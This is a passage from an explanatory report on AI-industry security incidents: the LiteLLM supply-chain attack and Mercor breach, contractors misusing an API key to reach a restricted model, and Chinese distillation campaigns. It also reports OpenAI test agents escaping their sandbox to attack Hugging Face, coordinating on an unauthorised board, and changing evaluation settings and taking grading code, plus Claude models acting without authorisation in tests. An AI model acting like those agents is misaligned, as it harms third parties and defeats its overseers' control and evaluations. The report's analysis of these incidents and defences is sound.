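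This is the same kind of evidence that CyCraft used against Chimera, and it has the same weakness, since the eastern US time zone also includes much of Canada and several Latin American countries. CNCERT did not name the victims, so outsiders could not ask them what had happened. CyCraft kept its Taiwanese clients anonymous too, but Fox-IT's separate investigation in Europe supported part of its account, and NXP later confirmed that hackers had stolen from it. The NSA's past operation against Huawei makes the Chinese accusations plausible but does not prove them. China's record also does not prove that it was behind every theft from a chipmaker.

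## Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. Like NXP, OpenAI kept its break-in quiet. It told its staff and board that April, but the public did not find out until The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

### The OpenAI staff forum

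The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times article, cites two unnamed people familiar with the incident who said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI says the hacker did not get source code or customer data either, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*.

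A forum can still be a good place to steal algorithmic secrets. Researchers explain their ideas to each other there in plain language, and the secrets that Dario Amodei valued at $100 million were only a few lines long. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such secrets the stolen discussions contained.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI did not announce the theft because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. That decision is legally defensible because American rules on reporting data breaches mostly protect personal information, so a company can lose valuable trade secrets without having to tell anyone.

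OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend. The company had concluded that the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government, and therefore no threat to national security. But linking a hacker to a government is difficult, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to investigate.

Some employees also thought the company was taking security too lightly. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated, while OpenAI said it had nothing to do with his security concerns.

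### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The breach at Mercor in March 2026 is much better documented. Mercor is a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The intruders got in through a supply-chain attack, in which attackers first compromise software, equipment or a supplier that the target trusts. In this case the compromised software was LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their applications to many companies' AI models.

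A group called TeamPCP began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. According to the security company Akamai, the group reportedly used an access token stolen from the Trivy project three weeks earlier. An access token lets a program log in without a person. On 19 March, the group used the token to tamper with 76 of the 77 versions of a component that runs Trivy automatically whenever a company builds its software.

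LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy in this way. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that this probably exposed the project's own keys because of three weaknesses in how it prepared new releases. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version that someone had checked. Every stage of the build shared one computing environment. That environment also held the permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM, so a tool that only needed to inspect the code could read them.

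On 24 March the attackers used the stolen keys to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second at 10:52. The attackers had not changed LiteLLM's published source code, so a programmer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

Both versions searched the computer for passwords and keys, including those for cloud services and databases, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The second version ran whenever the computer started any Python program, whether or not that program used LiteLLM.

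*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by the AI research company FutureSearch, describes an attack that was discovered because the attackers made a mistake. Their malicious program kept launching copies of itself until an engineer's machine crashed. A code editor plugin had automatically downloaded the compromised version to FutureSearch's system. When users posted a public warning on LiteLLM's project page, the owner's account closed it and hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with spam. From this, FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the owner's account too.

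### How long the poisoned versions were available

Accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ by a factor of almost four. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figures are the most reliable because it runs the registry, carried out the quarantine that stopped the downloads, and gives a breakdown of the delay. By its account, the first user reported a problem after 79 minutes, and staff acted 72 minutes later. Counted from the first upload, that puts the quarantine at about 13:10 UTC. The download counts also support the longer period. Both counts cover the same two versions, so if Hnyk's is correct, some 72,000 downloads must have happened after his 46 minutes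 ended. LiteLLM and PyPI finished deleting the files at 16:00 UTC, and LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the library before then to check their machines.

None of these figures counts victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same library hundreds of times a day, and some downloads never run. In August the security company Corgea (2026) relayed an estimate that the poisoned versions had exposed about 434,000 automated build systems at more than 2,500 organisations. That roughly agrees with Mercor's statement that it was one of thousands of affected companies, though exposure does not mean that thieves used the stolen keys.

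### What the intruders took from Mercor

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which the company sent to affected experts in June, confirms that the intruders had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" them. Their access was short compared with the two years that hackers spent inside NXP, but six days is long enough to copy a lot of data. LiteLLM had published its warning on 24 March and told users to replace every key on an affected machine.

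Lapsus$, the extortion gang that had earlier broken into Nvidia and Samsung, said it had taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had some genuine material, but they don't confirm the total. The Record reported a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes". That figure may cover only part of the same collection, because *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, whose lawyers are suing Mercor, attributes about 939 gigabytes to source code and internal systems data alone.

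How the data reached Lapsus$ is also unclear. TeamPCP carried out the attack on LiteLLM, and researchers at the security company Wiz said the group had begun to work with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. Such a partnership would make sense, because poisoning a popular library produces more stolen keys than one group can easily use, and extortionists have experience turning access into money.

| Subject | What Mercor says | What others claim |
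|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The intruders downloaded data, with no total given | Up to four terabytes, according to Lapsus$ |
| Experts' personal information | "Very limited subset" of nearly five million people | More than 40,000 people, according to a lawsuit |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" effect | Training datasets and details of secret projects, according to unconfirmed reports |
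| Mercor's own secrets | No public details | Source code and database records, according to Lapsus$ |

The figures for people may be compatible, since 40,000 is less than one percent of five million. Those people could still suffer serious harm. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) counts at least seven class actions by 23 April. Plaintiffs allege that the stolen material included interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the suits and says there is no evidence that anyone has used the data fraudulently.

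### How the AI developers responded

Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Contractors assigned to Meta's projects could not log hours until the work resumed, according to WIRED (2026). OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said the incident had not affected its users' data. Anthropic did not immediately respond to WIRED and later declined to comment to The Wall Street Journal, according to the Journal report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that Anthropic was also investigating.

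The developers had reason to worry about more than the datasets, because training examples often come with instructions for the experts who write them and rules for grading the results. A competitor who sees these can tell which skills a developer is trying to improve and what it considers a good answer, and can commission similar work from another supplier. Mercor works for several leading developers, so one intrusion could expose the plans of competing companies.

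The intruders probably did not get much of this. In its final account of the investigation, Mercor (2026) says that many customers have their experts work on the customers' own platforms, so Mercor did not hold most of their material. This is plausible, and nobody has publicly shown that a developer's training methods leaked. But Mercor has a strong interest in reassuring its customers, it did not define "very limited", and it shared its detailed findings only with each customer.

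Meta's suspension of its work with Mercor is well established, but accounts of its final decision conflict. Only Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has permanently ended the relationship, whereas Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Both could be true if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab, or if Meta made its decision after that statement.

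### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Contractors can also give outsiders access to a model that its developer has chosen not to release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company restricted it to selected organisations. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, describes the restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, as a way for those organisations to use the model for defence.

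Anthropic said in an August risk report that some contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply people to grade and correct models' answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. An API lets customers' software send requests to a model without receiving the model itself, and the developer uses the key to check who is allowed access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used the key to run models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, including about two in which Mythos Preview was available through it.

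Anthropic's own monitoring missed weeks of unauthorised use, and the company learned of the misuse from an outside tip. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes and fixed the flaw the same day.

The platforms the contractors used also lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology. The gap lasted 11 months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's report. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered these platforms in its previous risk report, and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

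On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group combined this person's access with information from the Mercor breach. Anthropic said at the time that it had found no sign of activity beyond one supplier's systems.

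The two accounts may describe the same incident. Both involve a contractor's access in April, and two weeks roughly fits the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. But Anthropic described a stolen API key and did not mention a forum, and nobody has publicly confirmed the connection. If the Mercor link is right, stolen data from one supplier helped people misuse access at another within a month.

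### Using a model without holding its weights

Neither account involves the theft of Mythos Preview's weights. A user with an API key can send requests to the model and get answers, but the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can record each request, block some of them, limit how many a user sends, and end the user's access by cancelling the key.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on other computers for as long as they like. The developer can't see the requests or switch the model off, and the thief can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse. This is why AI companies guard weights more closely than access to their models.

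Unauthorised access can still do lasting damage, because the user keeps the answers. A list of unknown flaws in a popular operating system would be just as useful after Anthropic cancelled the key. Answers can also be used to train a competing model, although that usually takes a very large number of them. Missing filters make a stolen key even more dangerous, because filters are one of the main protections a developer keeps when a key is stolen but loses when the model itself is stolen.

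### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they got out of the test environment and attacked real computers on the internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, according to Nealon in *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*.

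In August, the research organisation METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was more likely to be finding out how OpenAI would score the test than stealing the answers.

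On 19 July, five agents also used the work of other agents to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to OpenAI's account as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026). They changed the settings of evaluations and retrieved private grading code. An employee who did this would count as an insider, but these agents got their access through a test that was meant to contain them.

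OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the claim.

Other developers have had similar failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking. In other tests, a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*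 (2026) that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during one of these tests. TeamPCP had used the same kind of repository to spread its poisoned versions of LiteLLM.

### Intruders without a sponsor

Investigators normally assume that a person or organisation wants what an intruder takes, so they look for a company that would profit from stolen chip designs, a government that would want airline passenger records, or a gang that will demand a ransom. This approach would not have helped much at Hugging Face. The agents had no buyer, and their apparent interest in a scoring system would have made little sense to an investigator who didn't know about the test. The hours when the agents were active are no help either, because software can run at any time.

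OpenAI started the agents and gave them a hacking exercise, so one could call it their sponsor. But there is no indication that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or wanted its data, whereas a state or criminal gang that sends hackers into a network has at least decided to break in.

The threat of prison may discourage an engineer from copying files, and sanctions may discourage a company from using them, but neither gives an AI agent in the middle of a task a reason to stop. Deterrence has to target the developer, which decides how to isolate the agents and who watches them. California's claim addresses those decisions. It depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen, whereas a trade secret prosecution has to prove intent. Nealon writes that the courts have given little clear guidance on liability in such cases and advises companies to examine their agents' permissions and technical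 limits.

The size of the attack also departs from earlier assumptions. RAND estimated that a standard operation by a leading state would take the equivalent of 100 people working for a year. The 700 agents METR counted are not equivalent to 700 skilled hackers, and the count gives little indication of how much each contributed. But a developer can start hundreds of agents without recruiting anyone, so the number of people available no longer limits the size of an intrusion as it once did.

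### Accidental leaks

Companies sometimes publish their own secrets by mistake. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic exposed the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, by posting a source map to a public registry of software packages. A source map links the compressed program that users install to the readable code that programmers wrote. It helps programmers find bugs, but it can also allow anyone to reconstruct the original code. The security company Halborn (2026) describes the leak as unrelated to the Mercor breach.

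The leak did not include model weights. Claude Code runs on a user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. Competitors could still study how Anthropic instructs the model, gives it tools and checks what it does. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an automatically generated entry in an AI incident database, notes that the leak was not a hack but that the code could help future attackers.

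The law treats an accidental leak differently from theft because nobody had to break in or betray an employer to get the file. US law allows a company to sue someone who uses a trade secret knowing that they received it by accident, but only until the information becomes generally known. After that, copyright still restricts what people can do with the code itself. Counting such leaks as espionage makes theft look more common than it is. The damage to the company can be just as great, and a final check of each package before publication would prevent much of it with little effort.

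### Shared software, contractors and long-lived keys

AI companies use a lot of software that outsiders maintain, and it is often installed automatically because other software depends on it. Hnyk found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them would have allowed a poisoned version to be installed. Developers can prevent this by specifying the exact version they have checked. LiteLLM did so for the packaged edition of its server that many companies use, and customers who ran that edition were unaffected.

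PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing any new release. A three-day delay would have protected a company from both poisoned versions, which were available for less than three hours. Waiting delays urgent security fixes too, so companies need an exception for those. But FutureSearch discovered the attack only because it had installed the new version immediately, so someone still has to test new releases while others wait. PyPI relies partly on volunteers who scan new releases for malicious code.

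Contractors are harder to replace than a software library because developers need thousands of people to write and grade training examples, and they usually hire them through other companies. Keeping the work on a developer's own platform limits what a thief can take from the supplier, which seems to have helped Mercor's customers. But it also gives the supplier's workers access to the developer's systems, where the Mythos Preview contractors found their key. A contractor who grades one model's answers should have access only to that model, with the same filters and monitoring as the public.

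Several of these intrusions depended on keys that stayed valid longer than necessary. The token from Trivy reportedly still worked after three weeks, and LiteLLM kept permanent publishing keys where every tool in its build system could read them. Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM is switching to keys that expire soon after each use, so a thief can't save one for later. Malicious software already running on a machine can still use a fresh key as soon as it appears. Companies therefore also need to limit what each key can do, and a key that a security scanner can read should never be able to publish software.

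## Copying a model by questioning it

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without breaking into the developer's network, by asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The copier never obtains the original model's weights, and the developer sells similar answers to any approved customer. People therefore disagree about whether distillation is theft, even when the copier lied to get an account.

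### How a student learns from a teacher

The model that answers the questions is called the teacher, and the one that learns from it is called the student. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and stores each prompt with its answer. The developer then trains the student to give the same answers.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

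Σₜ −log p_student(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

added up over all the stored answers. Here p_student is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. Lowering the total therefore makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

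An older form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities for every token *v* in the vocabulary, and not just the token it picked:

Σₜ Σᵥ p_teacher(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) × −log p_student(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Suppose the model being copied, called the teacher, is completing a sentence and gives "Sydney" a probability of 90 percent and "Melbourne" nine percent. A single answer shows only "Sydney", while the full probabilities also show that "Melbourne" was plausible and that thousands of other words were not. A company that owns both the teacher and the model learning from it can use the full probabilities, but an API customer usually sees only the chosen tokens. Collecting many answers partly makes up for this, because the frequency of each word across many randomly sampled answers approaches the probability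 the teacher gave it.

A teacher model can also write exercises for the student model or grade its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to produce grades for training a student model.

### What passes to the student

A student model mostly gains skill at the kinds of task its developer chose for the prompts, and some of the teacher's style. It does not receive the teacher's weights, training data or code. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation can put selected skills into a smaller and cheaper model, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips (carried in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

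That may not take many examples. In one project in the review, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Skills may also spread beyond the subjects in the prompts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own experiments, distillation could help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contained little about either. This is plausible, since better reasoning helps in most subjects, but Anthropic published no figures for the size of the effect.

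Safety behaviour transfers much less reliably. Many of a developer's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a student model trained on the answers does not get these programs. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training examples included refusals, but whoever is copying the model has little reason to collect refusals and can delete any that appear. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September it said that the safeguards do not transfer. The earlier wording is more accurate, because the student's developer decides which answers to keep and can add safeguards.

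The developer can also use a teacher to give its own model behaviour the teacher doesn't have. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

### How the campaigns get access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Chinese developers usually get access through resellers known as transfer stations. The resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

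Some resellers save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, so a developer can buy answers without sending any prompts. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts bought this way. It also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of setting up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so Anthropic inferred that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training.

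Anthropic says Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved at least some of them for training. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same to selected users of coding tools. It says Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

These users had not agreed to send anything to Anthropic. Their requests included company documents and working passwords. One request, from a user Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, included surveillance footage of a single person. If the account is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' secrets to an American competitor.

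Some campaigns also recovered reasoning that the developer meant to hide.

### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, but did not say how long the campaigns had lasted.

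In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying its model this way. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic published much larger numbers in a September report, dated the 10th by The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The daily averages below are Anthropic's totals divided by the number of days in each period.

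| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | No figure given | – | – |

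The June and September totals for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Alibaba's daily average was about two and a half times higher in the later count. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night, which is a lot for a person typing questions but not for a programmer whose coding agent sends a request at every step. A single account would have had to send 35 requests a second to reach the same total, and any provider would notice that. Moonshot spread its forwarded requests even more thinly, sending almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day.

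The totals overstate the number of answers that went straight into training a student model. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges made over ten days in June. Most of them were for cleaning up answers Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building the practice environments where its models train.

### Who could confirm the figures

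Anthropic has a strong interest in this dispute. It competes with the companies it accuses, and they charge less. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026). In its June letter, Anthropic also asked Congress to penalise the Chinese companies and tighten controls on the chips they can buy.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and other request metadata. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders have not seen the records. Resellers also make it harder to tell who sent a request, because one account can carry requests from several companies. Some of the accounts that Anthropic assigned to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek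 and Xiaomi.

Other AI companies could independently support Anthropic's claims if they recorded activity from the same networks. Anthropic said in February that unnamed industry partners had done so "in some cases". An auditor could examine Anthropic's logs under a confidentiality agreement, and a court could order an accused company to produce its training data. The forwarding claim is the easiest to test, because a Moonshot customer who kept a record of an unusual request could ask whether the same text reached Anthropic seconds later.

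The output of a suspected copy is weaker evidence. Chatbots sometimes name another company when asked who made them, but the web now contains so much AI-written text that a model could learn to do this without distillation.

Published research supports part of the accusation. The Reuters review cites an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The paper does not show that the company used fraudulent accounts or collected anything like 151 million exchanges.

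### OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI raised the subject a year before Anthropic. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model, OpenAI said it knew of groups in China trying to replicate American models and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect answers systematically, Just Security reports.

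Google's threat intelligence group reported that same month that it had detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. It said such attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world, which suggests that Chinese firms are not the only ones distilling models without permission. The three American companies have since agreed to share information about attempts that break their terms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide.

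The White House took up the issue in an April memo. On 22 July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Moonshot had released K3 six days earlier. Kratsios did not publish the information. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models, but not Fable.

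In the most detailed official accusation, a joint advisory issued on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Fable. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report, but the two accounts may not be independent, because some of the agencies' evidence may have come from the American developers.

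The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that Beijing ordered them. They also objected that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek had said in its own paper that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

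### The Chinese replies

The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. Alibaba also did not reply in June when the state-run Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

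China's Ministry of Commerce has replied in the companies' place. In July it said in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* that the accusations had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's CSET noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* that the ministry was both denying the practice and calling it widespread. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, but calling the practice widespread makes the denial less convincing.

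The ministry also pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the American ones they supposedly copied. This is weak evidence of innocence, since a developer can add distilled answers late in training. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) translates the full statement, which also objects to "unfair terms" such as American companies' bans on customers in certain countries. Chinese officials had been more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation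 as standard but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

The ministry is right that both countries' companies distil. Fortune reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use and adapt, so Thinking Machines didn't need false accounts. The ministry's comparison therefore doesn't address the complaint about how Chinese companies got access.

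### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. The distinction has legal consequences, but much of it is untested in court.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' answers to train competing models. But the person who accepted the terms may have been a reseller using a false name, and a company that later bought transcripts may never have accepted the terms. An American developer that won damages would still have to collect them from a company in China.

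Using stolen cards, stolen keys or invented identities is fraud, whether or not distillation itself is acceptable. If a reseller steals someone's key, that person is a victim even if the model's answers go into a harmless research project. It is harder to prove that an AI company that uses a reseller knew what the reseller was doing. MiniMax would find it much harder to claim ignorance if, as Anthropic alleges, it secretly owns a reseller.

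Theft of trade secrets fits less well, because a developer can hardly call an answer secret after selling it to a customer, and studying a product is lawful. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks compared learning from rivals to carmakers buying and examining one another's engines, and called it "par for the course". However, someone who buys an engine has usually made no promise about how to use it, and Databricks does not distil models whose terms forbid it. US law also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. Reasoning that a developer hides from customers is the best candidate for trade secret protection. Copyright is little help because the US Copyright Office does not register machine-written text without enough human authorship.

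Critics reply that AI developers built their own models from other people's work without asking. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over song lyrics that it allegedly copied to train Claude, and Anthropic says this was fair use. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

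That distinction applies to distillation too. If learning from someone else's text is legitimate, Anthropic has a weak moral case against a student model that learns from Claude's answers, but acquiring the material unlawfully is still wrong. The critics' argument therefore weakens the case for calling distillation "theft" much more than it excuses stolen keys. Fraud and breach of contract are better descriptions of most of what Anthropic alleges. As of June 2026, US export controls did not apply to distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

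### What the defences achieve

Banning accounts one at a time does little, because the resellers replace them. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another. Anthropic now looks for signs that many accounts belong to the same organisation, such as matching payment methods and timing, and tries to ban them together. It also uses classifiers to detect the repetitive prompts typical of distillation, and requires some users it suspects to prove their identity. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original text, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

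Anthropic has not published what share of distillation these measures stop, or how many legitimate customers they wrongly flag. It attributed about 190 million exchanges to Chinese companies in September, up from 16 million in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but there is no sign in the figures that the defences had reduced the total. The figures don't yet support Kratsios's argument in April that models built by distillation might not keep up as detection improves, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

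One case suggests that safeguards can have an effect. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection, so much of the problem moved to a competitor.

Identity checks cannot stop a company from buying transcripts of conversations that ordinary customers have paid for. They also take time and require people to hand over personal documents. A summary of a model's reasoning is less useful than the original to a programmer trying to find where an answer went wrong.

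The three US agencies suggested a more troubling defence, in which providers would subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that an innocent customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way to know. Even a good detector would produce many such cases. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent, and its detector flags 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 9,950 honest ones. Providers should instead ask suspected distillers for proof of identity, because an honest customer can then clear up the mistake, whereas one who unknowingly gets bad code or a wrong calculation may act on it.

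### Reading one layer through an API

Distillation copies a model's behaviour, but an API can also reveal some of the model's weights, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

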